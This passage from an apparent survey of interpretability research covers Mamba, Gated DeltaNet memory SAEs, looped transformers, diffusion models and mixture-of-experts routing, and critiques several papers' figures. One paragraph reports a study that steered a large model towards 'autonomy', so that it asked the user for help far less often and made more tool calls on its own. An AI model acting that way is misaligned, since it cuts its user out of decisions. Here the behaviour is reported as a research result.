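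The matrix is more useful for choosing interventions. In *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025) set single entries of the matrix to zero over nine consecutive layers, on 672 facts that all their models got right. Cutting the link from the subject to the last token in fairly late layers lowered the probability of the correct answer in both Mamba and GPT-2. But the words that state the relation mattered in early layers for GPT-2 and in late layers for Mamba.

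They could also use the decay rates, which attention heads don't have. Blocking the slowest-forgetting third of the channels did about as much damage as blocking all of them, while blocking the fastest-forgetting third did almost none. This fits the idea that slow-forgetting channels carry facts between tokens.

Some information can still pass through the convolution, so a link may matter even if cutting it has no effect. In one Mamba model, removing the last token's link to itself in the final layers raised the probability of the correct answer to nearly 1, however low it had been before. Endy and colleagues do not explain this result.

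### Activation bottlenecks

In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Sunku Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used interpretability to improve performance. In a Mamba with 130 million weights, a method that splits the weights into sparsely used parts pointed to layer 20 as a bottleneck. Using hidden attention to weight the layer's states, they selected 668 of 768 activation dimensions that vary strongly with the step size Δ. Removing any one of 435 of these lowered next-token accuracy by at least 2%, so they multiplied those 435 by 5. They multiplied another 155 by 2.

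They tuned the multipliers on general text and applied the same procedure to other models. They report an average improvement of 8.27% for seven state-space models across six benchmarks, although the seven include versions of Mamba that they had already modified. Excluding cases with no gain, the average is 23.0%. If those cases count as zero in the 8.27% average, only about a third of the model-benchmark combinations improved.

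Other numbers in the paper are hard to reconcile. It reports that Mamba gained most on IFEval, a test of following instructions, but in the experiment that compares steering targets, steering layer 20 leaves the IFEval score unchanged at 72.5%. The unsteered model also gets 100% accuracy on LongBench v2, a test of understanding long documents, with each input cut to 256 tokens. A model this small would be very unlikely to do that if the evaluation measured understanding of long documents.

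Even a reliable improvement would be weak evidence that the researchers had understood the model. The intervention rescales 590 of 768 dimensions, which is too many to be a narrow bottleneck, and a search over multipliers can find a helpful setting without a correct theory of why it helps. Comparisons with other targets provide some support, since steering random dimensions lowered the IFEval score to 67.0% and steering other layers lowered it to between 59% and 69%. But those comparisons used the multipliers chosen for layer 20, and a fairer test would tune the multipliers separately for each target.

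The researchers also used the diagnosis to design a new architecture, Stable-Mamba, which they trained from scratch. It did better on long inputs, but it combines seven changes that they didn't test separately, so the results don't show whether removing the bottleneck caused the gain.

Yarden and colleagues tied an intervention to an explanation much more closely in their phone-book experiment. Copying the step sizes for just ten digits changed the accuracy as their explanation implied. An explanation of layer 20 would need to yield equally specific predictions, including which inputs the model should do worse on.

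## Sparse autoencoders for recurrent memory

Hybrid language models combine attention layers with a larger number of recurrent layers. In Alibaba's open Qwen3.5 models, three recurrent layers called Gated DeltaNet layers come before each attention layer. Both kinds of layer add their outputs to a residual stream, so researchers can train ordinary SAEs on it. But each Gated DeltaNet layer also carries information from token to token in a memory matrix, which these SAEs don't receive as input.

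### Ordinary SAEs on hybrid models

In *Qwen-Scope*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2026) released SAEs for seven of their company's models: three Qwen3 transformers and four Qwen3.5 hybrids. Each family includes a mixture-of-experts model. The team used the same pipeline for all seven, training TopK SAEs on the residual stream at every layer. Almost all the SAEs had very few dead features (features that never activate). The only difference the paper mentions between the families is that extremely large activations, which the team filtered out, were most common in two of the Qwen3 models.

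The paper's evidence that the SAEs are useful comes from transformers. In one experiment, the team classified a text as toxic if any of a few selected features was active anywhere in it. On English text, this rule had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) above 0.90 with both Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, though the paper doesn't compare it with a linear probe. In another experiment, the team fine-tuned models with a penalty on features for unwanted languages. Qwen3-1.7B then slipped into Chinese in 0.22% of its responses, compared with 0.81% after ordinary fine-tuning.

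In *Qwen-Scope*, every usefulness test that names its models uses Qwen3, and one also uses Gemma and Llama. The paper does not compare SAE quality between Qwen3 and Qwen3.5. It therefore shows that the pipeline runs on hybrid models, but not that the features are as good as those from Qwen3.

Some independent evidence suggests that SAEs are useful on a hybrid model. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) trained nine SAEs on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, some after Gated DeltaNet layers and some after attention layers. Yap then trained linear probes on the SAE features and converted the probes into steering directions for the residual stream. Over 50 simulated agent tasks, steering towards autonomy after a Gated DeltaNet layer reduced requests for the user's help from 1.04 to 0.12 per task and raised other tool calls from 0.30 to 2.10. Steering failed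 for two of the five traits, although the probe for one of them was about as accurate as the probe for a trait that Yap could steer.

Steering towards autonomy had no detectable effect when Yap applied it only while the model was generating its reply. Yap concludes that the model computes its later behavior while processing the prompt, then carries the result forward in its recurrent memory. But the attention layers also keep information about the prompt, so the experiment can't show which kind of layer carried the result. Finding out would require examining or changing the recurrent memory itself.

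### A memory made of columns and rows

Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, introduced the design. For each token, a head computes a key k, a value v and a query q, as in attention. It doesn't keep a separate copy of every key and value, however. It combines them in a matrix S of fixed size:

S_t = α_t S_{t−1}(I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + β_t v_t k_tᵀ

o_t = S_t q_t

Here I is the identity matrix, and α_t and β_t are numbers between 0 and 1 that depend on the input. The head first erases a fraction β_t of what the memory holds under the key k_t. It then multiplies the remaining memory by the forget gate α_t and adds the new value v_t under the same key. The added term, v_t k_tᵀ, is a column times a row, so it is a rank-1 matrix. The head's output o_t is what the memory returns for the current query.

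Suppose the memory starts empty, keys have length 1 and β is always 1.

| Token | Key | Value | α | Top row of S | Bottom row of S |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (1, 0) | (2, 1) | 1 | (2, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (0, 3) | 0.5 | (1, 0) | (0.5, 3) |
| 3 | (1, 0) | (4, 0) | 1 | (4, 0) | (0, 3) |

The second token halves the first token's value and stores its own value under a different key. The third token reuses the first key, so its value replaces what was left of the first value and does not change the second value. A query of (1, 0) now returns (4, 0).

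That output does not show that the memory also holds (0, 3). A residual-stream SAE can detect what a head reads from memory at the current token, but not what stays there for later. A 128 by 128 matrix can hold at most 128 mutually orthogonal keys, and beyond that the stored values start to interfere with one another.

The contents of a recurrent memory can determine a model's answer. Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, gave Qwen3.5-9B a list of eight pairs, such as mango=wood, and asked for the value of one word. An attention layer looks up the answer, but the three Gated DeltaNet layers just before it determine which pair it looks up. When the researchers replaced those layers' output at the last token with the output from a prompt that asked about a different word, the model gave that other word's value in 99% of cases. Copying the layers' recurrent state also redirected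 the answer, so the memory carried information about which word the prompt asked about.

### A dictionary of matrices

One way to apply an SAE to this memory is to flatten the matrix into a vector. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, each head's matrix has 16,384 numbers, so every dictionary entry would need 16,384 numbers and could mix the writes of many tokens. *WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) instead restricts each entry to a column vector times a row vector, which takes only 256 numbers and gives the entry the same shape as a single token's write.

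Young trained these SAEs on the memory matrices the model produced while processing 5,000 web passages. Each SAE had 2,048 entries, with 32 active at a time. In the head Young studied most, only 316 of the 2,048 entries were ever active on held-out text. Some have a recognisable meaning. One is active at punctuation next to the numbers in a list, and another on fragments of names that the text has just introduced.

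### Replacing a single write

Because the entries have the same shape as a write, Young could test whether one can take a write's place:

1. At a token where the SAE is active, remove the model's own write and insert the most active entry, scaled by its activation. Then let the model continue.
2. Repeat the run with the write deleted and nothing in its place.
3. Repeat it with a random column-times-row matrix, scaled by the same activation.

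For each run, Young used KL divergence to measure how far the model's next-token probabilities moved from their original values. The learned entry changed these probabilities less than deletion did at 92.4% of 4,851 positions in three layers of Qwen3.5-0.8B. In a similar test on Mamba-2-370M, it did so at 88.1% of 2,500 positions.

| Median KL divergence | Learned entry | Write deleted | Random entry |
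| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, layer 1 | 2.07 | 2.82 | 3.58 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, layer 9 | 0.40 | 1.09 | 2.02 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, layer 17 | 1.82 | 2.58 | 3.43 |
| Mamba-2-370M, layer 24 | 0.97 | 1.62 | 2.32 |

The random entries show that having the right shape is not enough for a matrix to work. The learned entries often did less damage than deletion, but not always by much. At the median, the learned entry undid about 63% of the damage from deletion in layer 9, but less than 30% in layers 1 and 17. Even in layer 9, a typical entry changed the model's top prediction at about 40% of the positions where Young inserted it.

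The paper doesn't include the stricter control of replacing the write with an average write, which matters because deletion may leave the memory in an unusual state. It also reports that deleting writes wherever any of a large group of entries was active raised the model's average loss by only 0.005 bits per token. Such a small increase is hard to reconcile with the median divergence of 1.09 from deleting a single write in the same head.

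An entry can beat deletion without resembling the write it replaces. Young sorted the entries by their cosine similarity to the model's own writes. Entries with some resemblance (median similarity 0.26) beat deletion 91.4% of the time on average, and those with almost none did so 89.0% of the time. One entry had a similarity of about 0.01 and beat deletion at 94% of its positions. When Young scaled this entry up to the size of the model's write, it did 13 times as much damage as deletion. A high rate of beating deletion is therefore weak evidence that an entry captures what the model wrote.

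### Predicting the effect on the output

Young also derived a formula for how adding an entry to the memory changes a token's logit later on. For an entry with column v and row w,

change in logit ≈ G × (w · q) × (v · u)

where G is the product of the forget gates in between, q is the query that reads the memory, and u is the token's row in the unembedding matrix. If two gates of 0.9 and 0.5 leave G = 0.45, the query matches the row with a dot product of 1, and the column matches the token with a dot product of 3, the logit should rise by 1.35. A query at right angles to w would leave it unchanged. (Young prints the update rule with rows and columns swapped, but the formula fits the order used here.)

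The formula leaves out the erasing step and everything later layers do to the head's output, yet it explained a median of 98% of the variance in the measured changes on Qwen3.5-0.8B. The main text says this involved no fitted parameters, but according to the appendix, Young fitted G numerically, with a separate value for each combination of prompt, entry and token. Such a flexible fit could account for much of the agreement.

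The formula worked less well when Young used it to choose what to write. It predicted the direction of the change in a target token's logit in 84.6% of 2,000 trials, but the correlation between the predicted and measured sizes of that change was only 0.16.

Stronger edits could still change what the model generated. Young wrote the chosen direction into memory at three consecutive tokens, at three times the size of a normal write. Among targets the model initially ranked between 100th and 1,000th, the share that appeared in the next 20 tokens rose from 33.3% to 100%. The 300 trials behind this result seem to involve only two target tokens, each tried with 30 prompts at five positions. Targets that started much further down the ranking never appeared.

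### Larger models, other seeds and Mamba-2

On Qwen3.5-4B, learned entries beat deletion at 48% of 600 positions, which is no better than chance. This SAE had a lower reconstruction error than the one for the smaller model, so poor reconstruction wasn't the cause. The claim in an appendix that replacement succeeds more than 89% of the time at every model size contradicts the 4B result, and the table cited for it covers only how well the entries align with the writes.

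That alignment was also weaker in larger models. Among the better-aligned entries, the median cosine similarity was 0.26 in the 0.8B model, 0.15 in the 4B model and 0.09 in the 27B model. Young examined a different layer and head in each model, so size may not be the only reason.

Good alignment didn't guarantee success either. In DeltaNet, an earlier design without the forget gate, a few entries matched the model's writes almost perfectly (0.997), but replacement again worked only at chance. Young attributes this to the missing gate, without which the memory keeps accumulating and its main direction reflects the whole history rather than the latest write.

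Something similar may explain the 4B result. WriteSAE learns to reconstruct the entire memory, which blends the writes of many tokens, but the replacement test involves only one write. An SAE can therefore get better at reconstruction without doing better on the test. Young proposes adding a training term that rewards matching the individual writes.

Individual entries were also very unstable. When Young retrained the SAE from other random starts, fewer than 1% of entries had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.9. Paulo and Belrose found the same problem in ordinary SAEs, but they used a looser threshold of 0.7, so the results can't be compared directly. The sizes of Young's two groups varied by only 4% to 12%, but a researcher who labels a single entry can't expect to find it again after retraining.

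On Mamba-2, the replacement test succeeded, but the formula explained none of the variance. In 3,600 trials, edits based on the formula didn't make target tokens more likely to appear. Young attributes the differences between architectures largely to the shape of their writes and describes Mamba-2's as diagonal. Yang and colleagues, however, express Mamba-2's update as a value column times a key row, like Gated DeltaNet's but without the targeted erasing. If they are right, the shape of the write can't explain the difference between the two models.

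### How much the matching shape helped

Young trained ordinary SAEs on the flattened memory to check whether the dictionary needs matrix-shaped entries. At each position, Young then used the single column-times-row matrix closest to the SAE's reconstruction as the replacement.

| Beats deletion | WriteSAE | Flattened SAE, converted afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gated DeltaNet (Qwen3.5-0.8B) | 91.3% | 91.4% |
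| Mamba-2-370M | 82.9% | 76.3% |
| RWKV-7-1.5B | 45.3% | 47.8% |

A replacement for a single write must have the same shape as the write, but on Qwen3.5 the entries of the dictionary that produced it didn't need that shape. Matching the shape helped only on Mamba-2, and neither method worked on RWKV-7. WriteSAE's entries are still much smaller, and each has one column and one row that researchers can compare with the model's values and keys.

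Adapting SAEs to this memory therefore involved two separate problems. Young solved the first, which was to give the entries a form that the model can read. The second was to choose what the SAE should reconstruct, and the results on DeltaNet and the 4B model suggest that the accumulated memory is the wrong choice for explaining single writes. Because a token's write consists of a key, a value and a strength, researchers could train ordinary SAEs on the keys and values instead of the matrix.

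The word-lookup task would be a good test of either approach. If a dictionary entry represents "mango" in the memory that Zeng and colleagues copied between prompts, replacing it with the entry for "cherry" should make the model answer with cherry's value, while replacing it with an equally large but unrelated entry should not.

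## Networks that reuse the same weights at every step

A Gated DeltaNet layer applies the same weights at every token. Looped transformers run the same layers several times on each token, and diffusion models run a whole network many times to produce one image or passage of text. In all three, a component can do different things at different steps, so researchers have to trace a circuit across steps as well as layers.

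Reusing weights complicates standard experiments on Huginn, a looped language model with 3.5 billion weights. Huginn has eight distinct blocks and loops four of them, so with 16 loops it runs 2 + 4 × 16 + 2 = 68 blocks. Zeroing an attention head in a looped block removes it from all 16 passes, so the result can't show on which passes the head mattered. Patching the head on one pass at a time can show this, but takes 16 times as many experiments.

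### Fixed points in recurrent networks

Researchers analysed recurrent networks long before transformers existed. Barez and colleagues describe how Elman used principal component analysis in 1991 to follow a network's hidden state from word to word. Others extracted simple state machines from trained networks, and in 2015 Karpathy and colleagues looked for single neurons that tracked things like quotation marks and line length.

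Fixed-point analysis studies the update rule itself, h_t = F(h_{t−1}, x_t), where h is the hidden state and x the input. A fixed point is a state h* that the update leaves almost unchanged while the input stays constant. Researchers search for such states numerically and then approximate the network's behaviour near each one by

h_t ≈ h* + J(h_{t−1} − h*)

The matrix J contains the rates at which each unit's new value changes with each unit's old value. Small deviations from h* shrink along directions where J's eigenvalues have magnitude below 1, grow where the magnitude is above 1, and persist where it is close to 1.

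A network with a single unit might follow the rule h_t = tanh(2h_{t−1}), where tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Its fixed points are 0, 0.96 and −0.96. At each step, a small deviation from 0 roughly doubles, while a small deviation from either of the others shrinks to about 17% of its size. The state therefore settles at 0.96 or −0.96, so the network can store one bit.

*Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* applied this method to four recurrent architectures, training 2,880 networks on each of three tasks. In one task, the network receives three streams of pulses and must remember the sign of the latest pulse in each. A typical solution has eight stable fixed points, one for each combination of signs, arranged like the corners of a cube. Unstable fixed points between them direct the state towards the correct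 corner.

Similarity scores for these networks clustered by architecture, but the architectures looked almost the same when the study reduced each network to a graph of its fixed points and the transitions between them. The study left out the fewer than 10% of networks that had an unusual number of fixed points, so the architectures may look slightly more alike than they are.

In another task, networks had to add up one of two noisy inputs and ignore the other. All the architectures stored the running total along an approximate line of fixed points. The simplest networks used a single direction with an eigenvalue of 1, whereas gated networks spread the total over several directions. On this task, fixed points were a better guide to what the networks had in common than similarity scores, which could also be higher between a trained network and an untrained one than between two trained networks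 with different nonlinearities.

The method needs only a differentiable update rule, so it transfers easily between recurrent architectures. Holding the input constant is a bigger restriction, because a language model normally receives a new token at every step.

### Storing position by magnitude

Most interpretability methods for language models look for features that are directions. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) studied small recurrent networks that read up to nine random tokens and then had to repeat them in order. They found that the smallest networks store a token's position in its magnitude rather than its direction, which is the same wherever the token occurs.

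Suppose token A has the direction (1, 0) and B has (0, 1), and the network scales the first three positions by 1, 0.1 and 0.01. It then stores "A B B" as (1, 0.11). To repeat the sequence, it outputs the token with the largest value, A, and subtracts (1, 0). That leaves (0, 0.11), so the next token is B.

No linear probe can detect whether the third token is B. The second number is 0 for "A A A", 0.01 for "A A B", 0.1 for "A B A" and 0.11 for "A B B". The answer alternates between no and yes as the number rises, so no single threshold separates the sequences that end in B from those that don't.

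Csordás and colleagues tested three possible codes by trying to replace one token in the stored sequence and checking whether the network repeated the edited version.

| Edit assumes | 48 units | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate directions for each position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Separate directions for each pair of neighbouring tokens | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
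| A different magnitude for each position | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

Magnitude edits worked even on the largest networks, which do have separate directions for each position, so the success of these edits doesn't by itself prove that a network uses magnitudes. The evidence is stronger for the two smallest sizes, where linear edits failed and the networks' gates closed gradually over the sequence, as they must to shrink each successive token.

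A sparse autoencoder trained on such a network might find a direction for every token and reconstruct the state well, but none of its features would represent "B is second". A researcher could wrongly conclude that the network stores which tokens it received but not their order. It is unclear how common the problem is. This code suits the task of repeating a list in order. Csordás and colleagues suspect that something similar could arise in transformers and state-space models, but they didn't test either.

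### Planning in a Sokoban player

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a grid until each one sits on a target. The player can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Several papers study a network design with three convolutional recurrent layers, which run three times before every move. The network learned the game by trial and error, with no instruction to plan.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) used probes to find plans in the activations of a recurrent network that plays Sokoban, and showed that editing those plans changes the network's behaviour. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) ran similar tests on harder levels. A probe for the future movements of boxes had an F1 score of 86.4%, and edits based on it changed the network's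 action as intended 49.3% of the time. A probe for the player's own route had an F1 score of 72.3%, but edits based on it worked only 7.1% of the time. Reading a plan from the activations was much easier than finding a representation of it that controlled behaviour.

The plan also improved with extra rounds of computation, and six additional rounds before the first move raised the success rate by 4.7%. The network sometimes walked in circles before making a push, and its plan changed 60% faster while it did so than at other times.

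Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues then found that the plan could be read without probes (*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, 2025). Of the network's 96 channels, each a map with one value per square, 59 represent planned paths. A high value in a "box moves right" channel means that the plan includes pushing a box right from that square. Erasing what these 59 channels carried over from earlier moves lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. Doing the same to 37 randomly chosen path channels still lowered it by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

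The weights between these channels show how the network builds its plan. Small grids of weights extend a path by about one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles produce negative values, which the same weights pass back along the path to remove dead ends. Other weights make competing directions suppress one another until one remains.

Weight reuse made this network easier to explain, because the same few grids do the same job on every pass. The explanation also supported a successful intervention, in which multiplying the path-extending weights by 1.4 helped the network solve a 40 by 40 level, though it had trained only on 10 by 10 boards. The main mechanisms also appeared in four other training runs, but 21 channels remain unexplained. The researchers knew which square each value referred to because the hidden state has the same layout as the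 board, an advantage that won't carry over to language models.

### Lenses and probes on looped transformers

Looped language models could reason internally, one step per loop, instead of writing their reasoning out. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) looked for this in Huginn, using problems such as (9 + 8) × 2. The study applied both the logit lens and a "coda lens" to each block's output. The coda lens first passes the output through the two blocks Huginn runs after its loop.

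The two lenses gave contradictory results. For the last of the four looped blocks, the logit lens returned words like "friendships", while the coda lens returned digits. For the first block, the logit lens returned mostly numbers, while the coda lens returned general words like "answer". Part of the reason may be that Huginn's training did not require its intermediate states to suit either lens. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) explains that Huginn's training scored only predictions made after the coda, whereas the training of Ouro, another looped model, scored a prediction at the end of every loop.

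Lu and colleagues then used the best block for each lens to follow 67 problems that Huginn had solved. If Huginn worked step by step, the intermediate result should have become likely before the final answer, but both became more likely together in the early loops. This is weak evidence against internal reasoning, because the lenses may have missed it. Huginn's accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems is stronger evidence. It rose only from 3.1% to 4.9% when the number of loops increased from 4 to 32, but was 24.9% when Huginn wrote out its reasoning.

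A looped transformer receives no new tokens while it loops, so fixed-point analysis suits it well. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) found that three of the four models they tested, including Huginn, settle into a repeating cycle with a separate fixed point after each layer. For example, if one layer halves a number and the next adds 1, then starting from 0, the number after the second layer goes 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on towards 2, while the number after the first layer approaches 1. Layers that settle to different states in this way fit the sharp differences between Huginn's blocks.

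Attention patterns settle along with the states. In these three models, researchers can therefore infer what a head does in other late loops from its behaviour in one. Ouro never settled, and its layers' behaviour drifted when Blayney and colleagues ran it for more loops than in training.

However, the late loops may be the wrong place to look for reasoning. *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* (2026) argues that the algorithm runs in the early loops, before the state settles, and that attribution graphs of later loops would miss it too.

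*Inside the Loop* (Sesodia, Sock and colleagues, 2026) studied early loops on a task where every intermediate step has a known answer. The model reads 16 nodes linked in a ring, in shuffled order, and must name the node a given number of hops from a starting node. In a model that ran four layers eight times, linear probes could read the successive nodes roughly one loop at a time. An ordinary 32-layer transformer also solved the task in most runs at a suitable learning rate, but on four-hop questions its intermediate nodes became readable only in a burst between layers 26 and 30.

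The number of hops per loop depended on how many loops the model had, and models with few loops made several hops in each one. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) found that even a single model advanced mainly one node per loop on some inputs and two on others. Researchers therefore can't assume that a loop corresponds to a fixed step of an algorithm.

To test whether the model uses these states, Sesodia and colleagues replaced them with states from a run on the same ring with a different starting node. In two training runs, the model always gave the other run's answer once the copying came after the second loop, and in a third, once it came after the sixth. But an early copy would also work if it contained only the other starting node, and a late one if it already contained the answer. A stricter test copies the state from a run on a different ring. The model should then continue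 from the copied node along its own ring. That worked in only one of five training runs, so the evidence that the model passes along its current node is much weaker than the evidence that the node can be read from its states.

In Sesodia and colleagues' models, the logit lens followed every hop in only one training run for each number of loops, although probes succeeded in most runs. Lu and colleagues didn't train probes on Huginn, so they could have missed similar steps there. But Sesodia and colleagues' models were tiny and trained only on this task, so a general language model may not work this way.

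Attention heads seem to be more stable across loops than feared. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) summarised where each head in the last looped layer attends on every loop, and found no heads that switched roles in any of the language models tested. Byra and colleagues, however, have reported such heads in looped vision transformers. A head with a stable attention pattern could also still move different information on each loop.

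### Circuits in diffusion models

On each pass, an image diffusion model receives the noisy image and the current step number, and its activations change as the picture emerges.

In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) adapted attribution graphs to FLUX.1[schnell], a diffusion transformer that they ran for four steps. The model processes text and image in separate streams, which exchange information through attention. They trained a transcoder for each MLP they studied and gave it the step number as an extra input. Without that input, the text transcoders had twice the error or needed several times as many active features. The MLPs' computation varied enough between steps that one fixed dictionary of features fitted it poorly.

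The rest of the procedure was much the same as for language models. The step number also controls gates that scale each layer's output, but these are constant within a step. Tracing one graph took about 40 minutes on a high-end GPU.

Each graph explains one feature at one position and one step, not the whole image. Comparing graphs from different steps showed that the prompt's influence falls over the steps while that of the partly denoised image grows, as earlier work had found. But a graph of one step can't show how a feature at step 1 leads to another at step 2, because that influence passes through the partly denoised image.

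Mazur and colleagues tested the graphs by changing features and asking people to label the resulting images without telling them which had been altered. Some tests tried to overcome the model's tendency to give objects their usual colour. Changing features chosen from a graph succeeded more often than changing the target feature alone, and destroyed the object less often than changing features that were merely active at the same time. This is good evidence that the graphs identify useful features, but weaker evidence about timing, because most interventions changed a feature at every step, while the graph described only one. The graphs also leave out the last 38 blocks, so they can't explain how the model turns these features into the final picture.

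*DLM-Scope* (2026) applies sparse autoencoders to diffusion language models. In many of these models, a position can be blank at one step and contain a word at the next, so an autoencoder trained only on late steps might fit early ones badly. Giving the autoencoder the step number, as Mazur and colleagues did with their transcoders, might help. Researchers would also need to test a feature's description at several steps, because changing the feature before the model has chosen a word could have a different effect from changing it afterwards.

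## Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model sends different tokens through different weights. Methods that use only the residual stream carry over easily. Circuits are harder to trace, because changing an activation can also change which experts run afterwards.

### The router and the experts

In an MoE layer, the router is a matrix W_r that turns a token's vector x into one score per expert, s = W_r x. Softmax turns the scores into weights:

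g_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

The layer runs only the k experts with the largest weights and adds their weighted outputs to the residual stream:

y = Σ g_i E_i(x)

Many models first rescale the k remaining weights so that they sum to one. With scores of 2, 1 and 0 and k = 2, the softmax weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The layer leaves out the third expert, and rescaling changes the other two weights to 0.73 and 0.27.

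Most experts are gated MLPs:

E_i(x) = W_down (SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x)

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and the entries of the product in brackets are the expert's neurons. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which several groups have studied, has 128 experts in each of its 48 layers, and each layer runs eight of them per token. Some models also have a shared expert that runs on every token.

### Methods that need no change

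Because an MoE layer still adds its output to the residual stream, the logit lens, linear probes, steering vectors and residual-stream SAEs work on MoE models without modification. Qwen-Scope used one SAE pipeline for dense and MoE models, and Yap steered an MoE model towards autonomy.

Some methods even give more detail than before. Because y is a sum over experts, direct logit attribution can give each expert its own share of a logit. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, did the same for SAE features. An SAE trained on y computes an active feature's value from an encoder row w and an offset b, so

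f = Σ g_i (w · E_i(x)) + b

Suppose two experts run with router weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and their outputs have dot products of 1 and 4 with a feature's direction w. The experts contribute 0.7 and 1.2 to the feature's activation, so the one with the smaller router weight contributes more.

### When a patch changes which experts run

Suppose a layer has two experts, A and B, and runs only the one with the higher score. The residual stream is (x₁, x₂), where x₁ is also A's score and x₂ is also B's. Without the experts, the logit for "Paris" would be x₂. Expert A adds 2x₂ to it, and expert B subtracts x₂. In the original run the stream is (1, 0.9), so A runs and the logit is 0.9 + 1.8 = 2.7. A researcher then patches x₂ to 1.1.

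| Run | Expert | Logit for "Paris" | Effect of the patch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | A | 2.7 | |
| Patched, choice of expert held fixed | A | 3.3 | +0.6 |
| Patched, router free to respond | B | 0 | −2.7 |

Patching with the router's choice held fixed shows what the new value does within the original computation, while letting the router choose again shows what the model would actually do. The whole drop in the last row comes from switching experts, but someone who saw only that row might conclude that x₂ works against "Paris".

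Gradients can't predict the switch between experts. The logit is 3x₂ until x₂ reaches 1, where it drops from 3 to 0 and stays there. Integrating the gradient from x₂ = 0.9 to x₂ = 1.1 gives a change of +0.3, however fine the sampling, because the gradient doesn't include the drop. The actual change is −2.7.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma 4 26B-A4B by replacing an active expert with an inactive one in up to three layers at the last token of a multiple-choice question. They measured how much this changed the gap between the correct answer's logit and that of its strongest competitor.

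On 24 questions, they compared these changes with predictions from first and second derivatives at five points between the old expert's output and the new one's. The average error was 0.055 on Qwen and 0.122 on Gemma. When they kept the experts in the other layers fixed, the error fell to 0.0002 on Qwen and 0.0014 on Gemma. When the router could change those experts, using 20 points instead of five barely reduced the error.

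Fixing the experts changed the individual effects much more than their average size, which stayed at just over 90% of normal. The average alone therefore makes the switches look less important than they are. On Qwen, the effect with fixed experts differed from the natural one by 0.058 on average, more than half the natural effect's average size of 0.108. On Gemma, the difference was about 31%.

Xu and colleagues also built a better predictor. From one normal run, they record the router scores and the outputs of all experts, including unselected ones. They use these to estimate the intervention's effect twice, once with later experts free to change and once with them fixed, and add the difference to the derivative-based prediction. On the full set of 158 questions from three benchmarks, this reduced the error by 60–63% on Qwen and 22–47% on Gemma, depending on the benchmark. The predictor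 currently takes more computation than running the edited model, so it is more useful for diagnosis than as a practical tool. Edge attribution patching also relies on gradients and probably has the same weakness on MoE models.

### Removing or restoring a single expert

A researcher who ablates an expert must also decide whether the router can still select it. In the example with scores of 2, 1 and 0, deleting only the second expert's output leaves the first with a weight of 0.73. If the router can't select the second expert, the third takes its place and the first expert's weight rises to 0.88. The same expert could therefore seem important under only one of the two procedures.

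In *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) chose the first option for a causal tracing experiment. They added noise to the subject's embedding in prompts such as "Virginia State Route 33 is located in", then restored a layer's output at the last token. For this prompt, they measured the logit gap between "Virginia" and a wrong answer, "Milan". They used 128 facts to choose a layer and an expert, then tested them on another 128.

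In Qwen3-30B-A3B, restoring layer 44 recovered 0.90 of a logit on average, and restoring one of its experts recovered 0.46. Using that expert's contribution from a different fact had almost no effect (−0.03), so the contribution was specific to the fact. In Mixtral-8x7B, which runs two of eight experts, restoring layer 19 recovered 0.46, but restoring the chosen expert recovered only 0.10, less than the average for other active experts. Restoring the pair the router had selected recovered more than restoring other pairs. A successful patch of a whole MoE layer therefore doesn't show that a single expert is responsible.

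### Whether sparse routing makes neurons clearer

An expert handles only some inputs, so it might need to store fewer features and have less superposition. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) tested this by adding experts to the toy models of Elhage and colleagues. The models had 100 features and 20 dimensions, either in one dense network or divided among 4, 10 or 20 experts. The dense network stored the most features per dimension, and models with more experts stored fewer. Dense toy models also switch abruptly between ignoring a feature, giving it its own dimension and storing it in superposition. These transitions were more gradual in models with several experts.

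The MoE models showed less superposition than the dense network but reconstructed their input less accurately. Part of the trend may come from the measure, which divides by the number of active experts (one, two and five in the three MoE models). Dividing this way is correct if the formula weights each expert by how often it runs. But the paper also describes these weights as average router weights, which already sum to one, so dividing would lower the result for models with more active experts.

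When Chaudhari and colleagues call the experts more "monosemantic", they mean only that the features overlap less. Even if two features are at right angles, and so don't overlap, a neuron whose axis lies between them responds to both.

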